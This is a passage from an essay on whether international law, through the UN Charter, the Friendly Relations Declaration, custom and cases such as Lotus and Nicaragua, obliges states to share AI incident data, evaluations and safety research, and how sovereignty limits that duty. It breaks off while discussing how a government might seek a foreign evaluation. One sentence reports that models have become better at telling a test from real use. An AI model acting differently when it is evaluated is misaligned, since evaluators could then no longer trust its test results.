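# International legal duties to share AI safety information, and the limits set by state sovereignty

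## What AI safety information is, and how international law binds states

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and a few companies in a few states build them. Those companies, and sometimes their governments, know about dangers of these systems that nobody else knows about, such as hackers using a model to break into a network or a model behaving alarmingly in a test. People and institutions in many other states use the same systems without that knowledge. The question is whether international law obliges a state to tell other states what it knows about these dangers, and when its sovereignty (its right to govern its own affairs) entitles it to refuse.

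A "general-purpose" AI system can do varied tasks such as writing code, answering medical questions and summarising contracts, unlike a system that only reads X-rays. "Frontier" has no fixed threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, so the threshold rises as the systems improve. A legal text that used the word would need its own test. Some regulators look at how much computation went into training a model, but that test may not last, since developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

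### Three kinds of information

AI safety information is a collective name for incident data, evaluation results and safety research.

Incident data are facts about an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. AI companies' security analyses of cyberattacks are an example. According to Bengio and colleagues, these analyses indicate that malicious actors, some associated with states, use AI tools in their operations. The AI company is often the first to learn that its tools were used, because the attacker's requests pass through its servers, while the victim may know only that someone broke in.

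Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting scheme for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts all events that did or could have caused harm as incidents. A duty to report "incidents" would therefore cover near misses under the second definition but not the first.

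Evaluation results are findings from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Here too the company knows first, and its lead is greatest before release, when outsiders may not know that the model exists. Its government learns of the result if the company shares it or if the government's own testers get access. A score alone would not help another government much, because that government would also need to know how the testers got it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that good results on standard tests often fail to predict what happens after release.

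Safety research consists of methods and findings on making AI systems safe. For example, developers can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering its training data. Outside researchers do some of this work and publish it, so this kind of information spreads most easily. But training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Research that requires experiments on such systems will mostly happen inside those companies. Outsiders may also know that filtering works without knowing whether a given company does it, since companies usually say little about their training data.

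Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. Bengio and colleagues list intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the models, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material. Developers are disclosing less over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish basic facts, such as the size of the training dataset, for several of their largest systems.

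### Why one state may need what another holds

According to the same index, the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, while France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong produced one each. Companies alone accounted for 87 of the 95 notable models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and the research organisation Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the figures show a rough pattern rather than a complete count.

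AI use is distributed quite differently from AI development. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The share was highest in the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (63.4%), while the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Singapore is among the seven countries that, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, have a model in the world's top 200. The usage estimates come from Microsoft's own data, which the company adjusts for market share and internet access, and they cover generative AI of every quality.

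A small number of AI models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect everything that depends on it. Suppose a hospital in Singapore runs software built on an American model, and the American company discovers that the model gives dangerous advice on doses when a question is phrased in a certain way. The hospital then faces a risk that only the company knows about.

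Singapore could, to some extent, find the fault by itself. Testing a model is far cheaper than building one, and if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make the model work), any competent laboratory can run and probe it. For 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025, however, developers gave access only through an interface, where outsiders can send questions and receive answers but do not hold the model itself. Singapore also cannot learn from testing what went wrong last month in a hospital in Ohio. Incident data are the one kind of safety information that a state cannot recreate with money and talent. Perset and colleagues want countries to report incidents in a common format so that policymakers can learn from harms elsewhere and stop them from happening again.

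A state might also try to escape this dependence by building models at home. More governments now pursue such "sovereign AI" strategies, although Stanford HAI notes that advanced model development and large-scale computing remain in a small number of countries. Most states will therefore need information from others for some time. This need does not give them a legal right to the information, and another state may withhold it unless a rule of international law requires it to share.

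### Treaty, custom and general principles

International law has no parliament that can make laws for states without their consent. Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, lists three main sources of law: treaties, custom and general principles.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have consented to it. The UN Charter is a treaty that nearly every state has joined, so it is the natural place to look for a duty that all states share. Most treaties on dangerous technologies are narrower and impose only the duties their wording covers. For example, a duty to report a nuclear accident does not extend to an AI accident merely because both are dangerous.

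Customary international law is harder to identify than treaty law because states do not sign it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the test in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). The conclusions are not binding, but the Commission describes them in its commentary as the approach that states, international courts and most authors already follow. A rule of custom requires a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Whoever claims that a rule exists must show each element separately.

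Suppose twenty governments regularly send one another the results of their AI evaluations. For a customary rule to emerge, the practice would have to be consistent and sufficiently widespread and representative, and twenty governments out of more than 190 may well be too few. The International Law Commission requires no particular duration, so the newness of frontier AI would not by itself prevent a rule from emerging. Motive would be harder to establish, because the governments would have to share results in the belief that the law requires it. If they share because they find it useful, or because an informal arrangement encourages it, the practice is a habit, which the Commission expressly distinguishes from law. Evidence of the belief could come from public statements, diplomatic letters, government legal opinions or the judgments of national courts. A state's silence can also count as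 evidence if the state was in a position to react to the practice and the circumstances called for a reaction.

A state can also exempt itself from a new rule of custom if it objects while the rule is still forming, makes its objection clear to other states, and keeps objecting. If the rule concerned AI, objections from just one or two states could exclude most of the frontier companies from it. A state cannot exempt itself this way from a rule that has already formed, so it could avoid a duty to share AI safety information by objecting only if that duty were a new rule rather than an application of an old one.

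The third source is general principles of law, which are shared by legal systems around the world. One example is the principle that a party must carry out its obligations in good faith. General principles seldom require a state to do something as specific as handing over a test report. They mostly govern how a state performs duties that arise from other sources.

Besides these sources, states adopt many texts as political commitments, including most resolutions of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can settle some matters inside the UN, such as its budget, but it generally makes only recommendations to states, and a state that disregards a recommendation does not break the law. This is true even of recommendations with broad support, such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in 2021,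 by the count in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The same paper predicted that treaties on many AI issues would be impossible in the short and medium term, and that progress would at first depend on non-binding agreements.

Non-binding texts can still matter in law. A resolution cannot by itself create a rule of custom, but under the Commission's test it can be evidence of one or help one to develop. Its weight as evidence depends on its wording and on what states do afterwards. A text that "encourages" states to share information "on a voluntary basis" is poor evidence that they believe they are obliged to, and if anything suggests that they do not.

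### Conduct and result

Binding rules can impose obligations of conduct or obligations of result. A private tutor who agrees to prepare her lessons, turn up and teach properly has an obligation of conduct, which she can meet even if the pupil fails the exam. If she also agrees to register the pupil for the exam by Friday, she has an obligation of result, and she breaches it if the pupil is not registered by then, however hard she tried.

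A treaty clause that requires a warning within a day of an accident is an obligation of result, which a state breaches if the warning does not go out in time. Duties to cooperate, or to prevent harm to other states, are usually obligations of conduct, which require a proper effort. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* gives an example for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with little supervision. International law "arguably" requires a state that allows such agents on its territory to take care, and to seek to prevent or reduce the harm that they may do abroad. Because the duty is only to "seek to" prevent or reduce harm, a state that makes a proper effort does not breach it even if the harm occurs.

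A state that complains about a breach of such a duty must therefore show what a proper effort would have been, which usually depends on what the other state knew. Just Security points out that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while AI agents can be unpredictable. A government could hardly claim that the harm came as a surprise after reading a worrying evaluation, but it might try to if it had never asked for the evaluation. The rule therefore gives governments a reason to avoid learning about risks, unless the effort the law demands includes finding out about them.

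### Companies

Companies are the first to know most AI safety information, and the international rules that bind states do not bind companies directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to prevent and mitigate harm, but no international court can hold them to this. Companies also cannot create customary international law through their own conduct. If every frontier AI company published all its evaluations, that would not be state practice as the International Law Commission defines it, although it might be relevant in assessing what states do.

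In the invented hospital case, Singapore would have no claim under these rules against the American company. Any claim it had to the information would be against the United States. The United States could pass on only what it already held or had the power to obtain, for instance under a domestic law that makes companies report incidents. If it had no such power, it might have nothing to hand over, and the dispute would then be about whether it should have acquired that power.

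A European regulator can learn of an AI incident directly from an American company, even if the United States has no duty to inform the European Union (EU). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several others have signed the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act, and according to Bengio and colleagues, signatories commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies have an interest in good relations with the regulator of such a large market. A small state has less bargaining power, so it has more reason to care whether the company's home state has a duty to share information with it.

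## The duty to cooperate in the UN Charter

The United Nations Charter, signed in 1945, contains no clause on sharing information about dangerous technology. Any such duty would have to come from its general provisions on cooperation. The relevant ones are Articles 1(3), 2(2), 2(5), 55 and 56.

### What the five provisions require

Article 1(3) lists among the UN's purposes cooperation in solving "international problems of an economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian character". This is an aim of the organisation, so it does not by itself create a duty for any member. It matters mainly for interpretation, because lawyers read members' duties in light of the UN's purposes.

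Under Article 2(2), members must fulfil in good faith the obligations they have assumed under the Charter. Delegates at the San Francisco conference, which finalised the text, disagreed about whether "in good faith" added anything. The American delegate thought it enough that a state fulfils its obligations, whatever its state of mind. Kolb (2002) writes in *Article 2 of the Charter of the United Nations*, a commentary with Müller, that another delegate, Rolin, persuaded the doubters by explaining that a state must keep to the spirit of its undertaking as well as the letter. The clause governs how members carry out their obligations, which normally have to come from another source.

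Article 2(5) requires members to give the UN "every assistance in any action it takes" in accordance with the Charter. This duty begins only when the UN acts, and what members must then do depends largely on which organ is acting. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can discuss a matter, start studies and make recommendations. The Security Council can make decisions, which members agree under Article 25 to carry out. If the Council found that an AI incident threatened international peace, it could order states to disclose what they knew. As permanent members of the Council, the United States and China, which produce most of the world's notable AI models, could each veto the order.

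Articles 55 and 56 are in Chapter IX of the UN Charter, on economic and social cooperation. Article 55 requires the UN itself to promote higher standards of living, respect for human rights, and "solutions of international economic, social, health, and related problems". In Article 56, the members "pledge themselves to take joint and separate action in co-operation with the Organization" to achieve those aims. Article 56 is the only one of the five provisions in which members promise action of their own on a subject such as health, so a Charter-based argument for sharing AI safety information has to rely on it.

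The drafting records only partly clarify what the promise means. In *Co-Operation*, Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall (2020) found that some delegations worried about the words "separate action", while others answered that the Charter protected domestic affairs elsewhere (Article 2(7) is the main safeguard). The words stayed in, and Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall infer that states committed at least to making individual and collective diplomatic efforts, and perhaps to more.

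UN organs did little to specify what Article 56 requires. The United Nations' *Article 56*, an official survey of practice in the 1970s, found that only a few decisions of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council referred to the article, mostly in their preambles. In a 1971 resolution, for example, the Council recalled the pledge, including the words on health problems, but only recommended that members intensify their efforts. The survey cautions that the organs may also have had Article 56 in mind when they referred generally to Charter obligations.

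### "Shall" and "should" in the Friendly Relations Declaration

States returned to the subject in the *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. The Friendly Relations Declaration, resolution 2625 in the Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970), sets out seven principles, including the duty of states to cooperate. The wording of that duty changes from passage to passage.

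| Passage | Operative words | What states are to do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | "have the duty" | Cooperate with one another, whatever their political, economic and social systems, to maintain peace and promote economic progress and the general welfare |
| Clause (a) | "shall" | Cooperate in maintaining international peace and security |
| Clause (b) | "shall" | Cooperate in promoting human rights and eliminating racial discrimination and religious intolerance |
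| Clause (c) | "shall" | Conduct economic, social, cultural, technical and trade relations in accordance with sovereign equality and non-intervention |
| Clause (d), for UN members | "have the duty" | Take joint and separate action in cooperation with the UN, as the Charter provides |
| Closing paragraph | "should" | Cooperate in economic, social and cultural fields, in science and technology, and in promoting economic growth |

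The text uses only "should" for science and technology. Clause (c) uses "shall" for technical relations, but it requires states to respect one another's sovereignty, which helps a state that wants to withhold information more than one that wants to obtain it.

The negotiators seem to have chosen the weaker verb deliberately. A proposal from the non-aligned states used "shall" for the provision on cooperating to promote economic growth, but the final text uses "should". Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall, citing an encyclopedia entry by Rüdiger Wolfrum, describe the mixture of verbs as a compromise. Western delegations did not want to imply that a general legal duty to cooperate existed, while developing and socialist states wanted such a duty.

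The way a state describes its request for AI safety information therefore matters. If it asks for research on filtering training data, it is asking for scientific cooperation, which the Declaration says states "should" provide. If it asks what a foreign company knows about a cyberattack on its power grid, it can invoke peace and security, where the Declaration says states "shall" cooperate. A request for an evaluation of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could fall under either heading. The Declaration contains no rule for choosing between them, although states have to interpret each principle in the context of the others.

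### How the Declaration can be evidence of law

A lawyer can use the Declaration as evidence of law in two ways.

One way to read the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration is as a record of what states accept as law. The UN General Assembly declared that the Charter principles in the Declaration "constitute basic principles of international law". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice relied on states' consent to the Declaration as evidence that they regarded the ban on the use of force as customary law.

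The other is to use the 1970 Declaration to interpret the Charter. Human rights law has a model for this. Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall cite the scholars Bruno Simma and Philip Alston, who describe an approach that treats the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, also an Assembly resolution, as an authoritative interpretation of Articles 55 and 56. A lawyer might likewise use the 1970 Declaration to work out what "joint and separate action" involves.

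On either approach, the passage on science and technology is, if anything, evidence that states did not accept a duty to cooperate in that field in 1970. Later practice could have changed this, but an argument for the duty would then have to rely on that practice.

The Declaration has more force where states used mandatory words. In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence, the International Court of Justice concluded that all UN members must cooperate with the UN to complete the decolonisation of Mauritius. In support, it quoted the Declaration's passage on self-determination, a right that every state has a legal interest in seeing respected. That passage uses the word "duty", and the Declaration contains no comparable passage on AI safety.

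### The argument for a duty to share

The case for deriving a duty to share AI safety information from the Charter needs four premises:

1. Article 56 creates a legal obligation for UN members.
2. Frontier AI risk is a problem of the kind that Article 55 names.
3. Cooperation "with the Organization" extends to cooperation between states.
4. The general duty to cooperate yields a specific duty to share information.

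If all four are true, a member that keeps such information to itself without a good reason breaches the Charter.

### Does Article 56 create an obligation?

The UN Charter's promise to work for higher living standards and solutions to the world's health problems sounds more like a political programme than a legal obligation. *8.1.1 General*, part of an online guide to the UN Watercourses Convention, a treaty on shared rivers, reports that lawyers have long disagreed about whether cooperation is binding or only a goal. It concludes that cooperation is "too broad to qualify as a rule", but still gives it a vital role in the law.

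However, Article 56 is part of a treaty, and "All Members" make the pledge in it. Even the Western delegations of the 1960s, which resisted a general duty, wanted the Declaration to emphasise the members' obligation to take joint and separate action with the UN. They disputed how far the obligation went and whom it bound. The pledge's breadth also seems a better reason to doubt that it creates precise duties than to doubt that it binds at all. Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall conclude that a minimum duty to engage with other states "certainly exists", although its content remains unclear. This is enough for the first premise and does not depend on custom. Custom is a separate basis for cooperation, which Foster, in *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, finds throughout the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change.

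### Is AI risk an Article 55 problem?

Article 55 does not mention AI or technology. The problems it covers must also be international, and a government could argue that the safety of software in its own hospitals is a domestic matter.

Some AI risks clearly fall within Article 55. If hospitals in many countries use a model that gives dangerous advice on doses, the fault is an international health problem in the ordinary sense of the words. The General Assembly also connected Articles 55 and 56 with technology in resolution 2658, adopted in December 1970, which cited the UN's responsibilities under those articles and called on governments to encourage scientific and technical cooperation. But the resolution was about bringing the benefits of science to all peoples, so it is weaker support for a duty to warn them of dangers.

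Security risks are harder to bring under Article 56, which refers only to the purposes in Article 55. Those purposes do not include maintaining peace and security. An epidemic caused by an engineered pathogen is still a health problem, so a claimant could probably argue that Article 56 covers evaluations of biological risk. A cyberattack on a military network does not clearly fall under any of the Article 55 purposes. In that case, the claimant would do better to rely on the Declaration's clause on peace and security, or on Article 2(5) if the UN had taken action.

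Wolfrum's *Solidarity* (2013) offers a more general test: whether a concern is common to the international community and states can manage it successfully only by acting together. Its examples include the high seas, the environment, human rights and peace. AI could be added, but only by showing that no state can deal with the danger alone. That is plausible for a powerful model that anyone can download, because a state's own rules do little to protect it from a model released elsewhere, but much less so for a chatbot sold in only one country.

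### With the UN, or with other states?

Members promise in Article 56 to act in cooperation "with the Organization". A state that helps UN bodies could therefore argue that it has kept its promise, even if it shares no information with other states.

The best reply comes from the Declaration, whose opening sentence refers to the duty of states to cooperate "with one another". A separate clause covers cooperation with the UN, which would be unnecessary if the whole duty concerned work with the UN. The drafting history is further evidence, since the non-aligned states proposed a text that covered only cooperation between states and did not mention the UN.

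But this evidence is about the Declaration rather than Article 56, the subject of the premise. The Assembly expressly provided that nothing in the Declaration prejudices the Charter's provisions or members' rights and duties under them. A state could accept a duty to cooperate with other states as a principle of international law and still deny that it promised this in Article 56.

A promise to cooperate with the UN matters more if the UN has a body that collects incident data and distributes them to members, because a state can then cooperate with the organisation and inform its neighbours in one step. Without such a body, the promise is of little use to a state in Singapore's position, which cannot point to a UN process that the other state has failed to support.

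### From cooperation to information

Many different acts count as cooperation. A government could fund safety research, train foreign regulators and send experts to UN panels without disclosing any AI incidents. Boisson de Chazournes and Rudall write that general international law provides the basic obligation to cooperate "but it is without specific meaning". The obligation's content comes from the rules of particular fields, such as human rights or environmental protection, and the Charter has no such rules for AI.

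States followed this pattern in the 1973 convention against apartheid. In its preamble they recalled the pledge in Article 56, and in separate articles they undertook to pass laws suppressing apartheid and to punish those responsible. This suggests that states did not think the pledge alone had settled what they must do, though the example is not conclusive because treaties sometimes restate existing duties.

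The reply relies on good faith. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought the words "in good faith" in Article 2(2) superfluous, because nobody can fulfil an obligation in bad faith. Kolb answers that Kelsen assumed it is always clear exactly what an obligation requires. Under the Charter this is often unclear, and no organ has final authority to interpret it. Good faith helps to determine what a member owes in a particular case, in light of the members' shared aims.

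When states have undertaken to solve a health problem together, only one of them may know the cause. In the hypothetical Singapore hospital case, American money for AI research would not help a doctor who is about to act on the wrong dose. Only the information would help, so a duty to cooperate that excluded it would achieve nothing. The argument for sharing is weaker for evaluation results and safety research, which Singapore can partly obtain without help. Good faith therefore supports a duty to share incident data more strongly than a duty to share everything known about AI safety.

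Even a duty to hand over a company's incident report would extend good faith considerably beyond its established uses. Kolb's examples of those uses include votes on admitting new members to the UN, the use of the veto and the ending of a headquarters agreement. In these cases, good faith limited how states exercised their rights or required them to work with the organisation.

The book *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* goes further than most by arguing that sovereign states must cooperate on matters of international concern even where no treaty requires it. On this view, they must investigate, consult and negotiate in good faith, and turn to mediation, arbitration or a court if negotiations fail. A state would find it hard to consult seriously about a danger without describing it. But two states could negotiate honestly over the terms on which one would release an evaluation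 and still fail to agree, so this duty to cooperate does not by itself require disclosure.

Wolfrum recalls that the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel thought a state owed others the help it owed itself, provided that they really needed it and it could help without neglecting its own duties. This comes close to a duty to tell Singapore about the dosing fault. Wolfrum says international law does not yet go that far, although he finds solidarity between states in particular fields.

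The COVID-19 pandemic is a discouraging precedent. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Grow Together or Perish Alone* (2021), Daniel Noroña argues that the Charter and human rights treaties oblige states to cooperate in a health crisis, but he also describes governments hoarding vaccines. The hoarding does not prove that the duty doesn't exist, but Noroña cites no ruling that the hoarding violated the Charter. A state gives up less by sharing a warning than by sharing a vaccine, because it still has the information afterwards. It may have other reasons to stay silent, for example if the warning would reveal a weakness in the model that attackers could exploit before the company repairs it.

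### A state that attends every meeting and discloses nothing

If all four premises of this argument hold, members owe one another a binding general duty to cooperate, which can require them to share information. If Article 56 is binding but "with the Organization" is taken literally, the duty extends only to the UN's own work. If even the first premise fails, Articles 55 and 56 are a programme of goals that members should pursue but that no one can enforce.

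A state with several frontier AI companies might attend every UN meeting on AI, make speeches and vote for the resolutions, but disclose no incident data, evaluation results or safety research.

If the Charter provisions on cooperation only set out aims, a state that refuses to cooperate does not breach them. This reading is simple, but it gives the word "pledge" no legal effect and is hard to reconcile with the Chagos opinion, in which the International Court of Justice wrote that members "must" cooperate. The lack of enforcement is a weak argument for this reading, because UN law in general has no uniform sanction or final interpreter, and few lawyers would conclude that none of it is binding.

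If the duty concerns the UN's own work, what a state must do depends on what the UN has asked for. If no UN body has requested the information, taking part in the meetings is probably enough. If the General Assembly has recommended that members report AI incidents, the state may decline, but it may not ignore the recommendation. Kolb, following a 1955 opinion by Judge Hersch Lauterpacht, writes that a member has "a certain legal obligation" to examine a resolution carefully and to give reasons if it rejects it. Some scholars accept only a duty to consider the resolution. Lauterpacht thought a state was more likely to violate good faith if it systematically refused to give due regard to UN recommendations.

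Kolb adds that the strength of this duty varies by subject and is greatest where states already cooperate closely, as they do on labour standards and on peace and security. AI is a newer subject, so the duty may be weaker there. A state could probably comply without disclosing anything if it gave a specific reason for refusing each request, such as a trade secret or a vulnerability it has not yet fixed, but it might breach the duty if it attended meetings and never answered requests.

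Some scholars believe that a state which votes for a recommendation can no longer deny that the recommendation binds it. Kolb considers this excessive, because governments know that they are expressing a political opinion when they vote. However, what a government says and does around the vote may bind it. If its diplomats had assured a meeting that it would report serious incidents, other states might have a legitimate expectation that it would. The government might then have to honour the assurance, at least until it publicly announced that it had changed its mind.

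Attendance alone would not satisfy a binding general duty to cooperate. Kolb treats good faith in the Charter as an objective standard, so whether a state's conduct serves the agreed aims matters more than whether its diplomats are sincere. Years of silence would be difficult to defend, since the state would surely have some information it could release with little harm to its interests. But a complaining state would struggle to identify a specific document it was entitled to. A court might find that the silent state had made no proper effort to cooperate and still have no basis for ordering it to release a particular evaluation.

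The duty to cooperate with the UN in its work has the firmest support, both in the wording of Article 56 and in the Chagos opinion, where the Court required members to cooperate "with the United Nations" in steps that the General Assembly would determine. It is reasonable to add a minimum duty to engage with other states. Together, these duties would oblige a state that withholds AI safety information to consider requests for it, respond and explain itself, but not to disclose the information.

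According to Kolb, a state that votes for a resolution may lose the right to object later that the subject lies within its reserved domain, the matters that international law leaves each state free to decide for itself. The silent state may therefore also have given up this objection by voting for the resolutions. A state that opposed them from the start could still raise it.

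## Sovereignty and the rule against intervention

A state that has opposed every UN resolution on AI can still object that its AI companies are its own affair. Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on who wants the information, because international law protects sovereignty through several rules that bind different parties.

Under Article 2(1) of its Charter, the United Nations is based on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Each state governs its own territory, and no state is legally subordinate to another, however large the other's economy or AI industry. The United States therefore has no better right than Singapore to keep evaluation results secret, but equality alone does not entitle Singapore to a copy of American results.

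Under Article 2(7), the UN Charter does not authorize the United Nations to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state or require members to bring such matters to it for settlement. The Security Council's enforcement measures are exempt from this rule. Article 2(7) restrains only the UN, so the United States could not rely on it to refuse a request from Singapore.

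The rule of non-intervention restrains other states. The Charter does not state it explicitly, and it rests mainly on custom. When the General Assembly adopted a declaration against intervention in 1965, the United States voted in favour but called the text "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". It made no such reservation in 1970, when the Friendly Relations Declaration repeated the earlier text's main points. The International Court of Justice (1986) noted this difference when it ruled on American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, and it treated non-intervention as binding custom.

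A state can also violate another's sovereignty without intervening in its affairs. In the same case the Court held that unauthorised flights over Nicaragua directly infringed its territorial sovereignty. An unauthorised flight that only takes photographs infringes sovereignty even if it puts no pressure on the government.

Article 2(7) and the rule of non-intervention both protect the reserved domain. Three cases from the 1920s help show how much of AI safety falls within it.

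### Who has to find a rule

In 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer in charge of navigation, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

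The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, agreed with Turkey in 1927. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Under this reasoning, a state may withhold AI safety information unless the state that wants it can identify a treaty or custom that requires disclosure.

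Under this presumption, a state that claims a prohibition exists must show that it does, and it may succeed. The Permanent Court examined the French arguments for a prohibition one by one before rejecting them. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. States later changed the rule on collisions by treaty, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now lets only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state prosecute.

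The Permanent Court also said in Lotus that the "first and foremost" restriction on a state is that it may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. A European regulator could not send inspectors to search a laboratory in California on the authority of European law. But the Permanent Court left states wide discretion to pass laws, for their own territory, about things that happened elsewhere. The EU can therefore make rules for a model sold in Europe even if an American company trained and tested it in the United States. Many lawyers now think the Permanent Court described this discretion too broadly and would require a real link between the state and what it regulates, which selling the model in Europe would provide.

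### A promise to share

In March 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship Wimbledon carry munitions to Poland through the Kiel Canal, because Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany had to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that its right to remain neutral was an essential part of its sovereignty, so it could not have given up that right in advance.

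The Permanent Court rejected this argument in 1923. It held that the power to enter into international engagements is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty", and that Germany's neutrality orders could not prevail over the treaty. Germany had to pay about 140,000 francs, mostly for the ship's delay.

A government that signs a treaty on reporting AI incidents therefore cannot later refuse to report them on the ground that sovereignty is inalienable or that its own secrecy law forbids disclosure. To refuse, it would need an exception in the treaty or another ground that international law recognises. According to *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty*, an article on the case, the Permanent Court managed to "circumvent" the tension between sovereignty and legal rules by treating treaty-making as an attribute of sovereignty. The word is apt because this reasoning explains only why a state is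 bound by what it has agreed to, so it cannot be used against a state that has agreed to nothing.

The Permanent Court agreed with Germany that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly if its meaning is in doubt, but held that a narrow reading can never contradict the clause's plain terms. A reluctant state would therefore have much more room to argue for a narrow reading of a promise to "exchange information on AI risks as appropriate" than of a promise to report every serious incident within three days.

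### The reserved domain shrinks as obligations grow

In November 1921 France and the local rulers under its protection issued decrees on nationality in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco. Some people born there to foreign parents became French if one parent had also been born there. Britain protested because the decrees covered people it regarded as British subjects. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, refused arbitration, arguing that nationality was too closely bound up with the constitution of a state. Britain took the dispute to the League of Nations, whose Council asked the Permanent Court whether it was solely a matter of domestic jurisdiction.

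In its 1923 opinion, the Permanent Court said that whether a matter belongs solely to a state is "an essentially relative question" that depends on "the development of international relations" (quoted in Melbourne Law School's case summary, *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*). The Court accepted that international law did not, in principle, regulate nationality, but added that a state's discretion is "restricted by obligations which it may have undertaken towards other States" (quoted in McHugh, 2015, *What was the Influence of Cosmopolitan Law on the Permanent Court*). Britain relied on treaties with Tunis and Morocco, and nobody could settle the dispute without interpreting them, so it was no longer purely domestic. The Court did not have to decide whether Britain's reading of them was correct.

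On this approach, each international obligation removes only the matters it covers from a state's reserved domain, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI as a whole is a domestic matter. A state's rules for licensing hospital software are normally within that domain. But a state that had promised by treaty to report accidents at nuclear reactors could not call such an accident a domestic matter just because an AI system caused it.

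A government might reply that the Charter protects states more than the League's Covenant did. The Covenant covered matters "solely" within domestic jurisdiction, while Article 2(7) covers matters "essentially" within it, which sounds broader. The change in wording could help a state whose treaty obligations affect its AI industry only marginally, but it would hardly help one that had agreed to disclose the information in dispute.

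Political commitments do not shrink the reserved domain in the same way. The United States Congress had accused Nicaragua's government of breaking solemn commitments, including on the composition of the government and human rights. The International Court of Justice accepted that a state can bind itself on domestic policy, even on how it holds elections. But it found that Nicaragua's leaders had made only an "essentially political pledge" to hold free elections. It added that even if the pledge had been legally binding, the United States could not have insisted that Nicaragua keep it, because Nicaragua had made it to the Organization of American States.

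A summit communiqué in which governments promise to test their models would usually fail for the same reason as Nicaragua's election plan. The Court's further point complicates claims under Article 56, in which UN members promise to cooperate "with the Organization", because a state might argue that only the UN can hold it to that promise. However, the Court was answering a government that had used force, so the passage does not necessarily prevent one UN member from complaining peacefully to another.

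### Coercion

In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state intervenes unlawfully if it uses coercion on a matter that another state may decide freely. These matters include a state's political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. The Court wrote that coercion "forms the very essence of" prohibited intervention.

The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, and the Court found that this clearly breached the rule against intervention. The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut the import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they systematically violated the rule. The Court disagreed in a single sentence, without explaining when economic pressure would become coercion.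 It did find that the embargo breached a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

The Court said it would define only the aspects of non-intervention relevant to the dispute, which was mainly about armed force. Its test is therefore easy to apply to support for guerrillas, but hard to use in most disputes about information.

### Four ways to seek a foreign evaluation

Suppose an American company has tested an unreleased model and found that it gives useful help to people trying to make a biological weapon. Another government hears of the tests and wants the results.

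#### Asking for the results

The government can ask the United States for the results. The subject may well lie within the American reserved domain, but a request is not coercive, since the United States can refuse without penalty. A letter asking the company to cooperate voluntarily is not coercive either. If the government's officials tried to enforce an order on American soil, they would violate the Lotus rule on territory, regardless of what information they sought.

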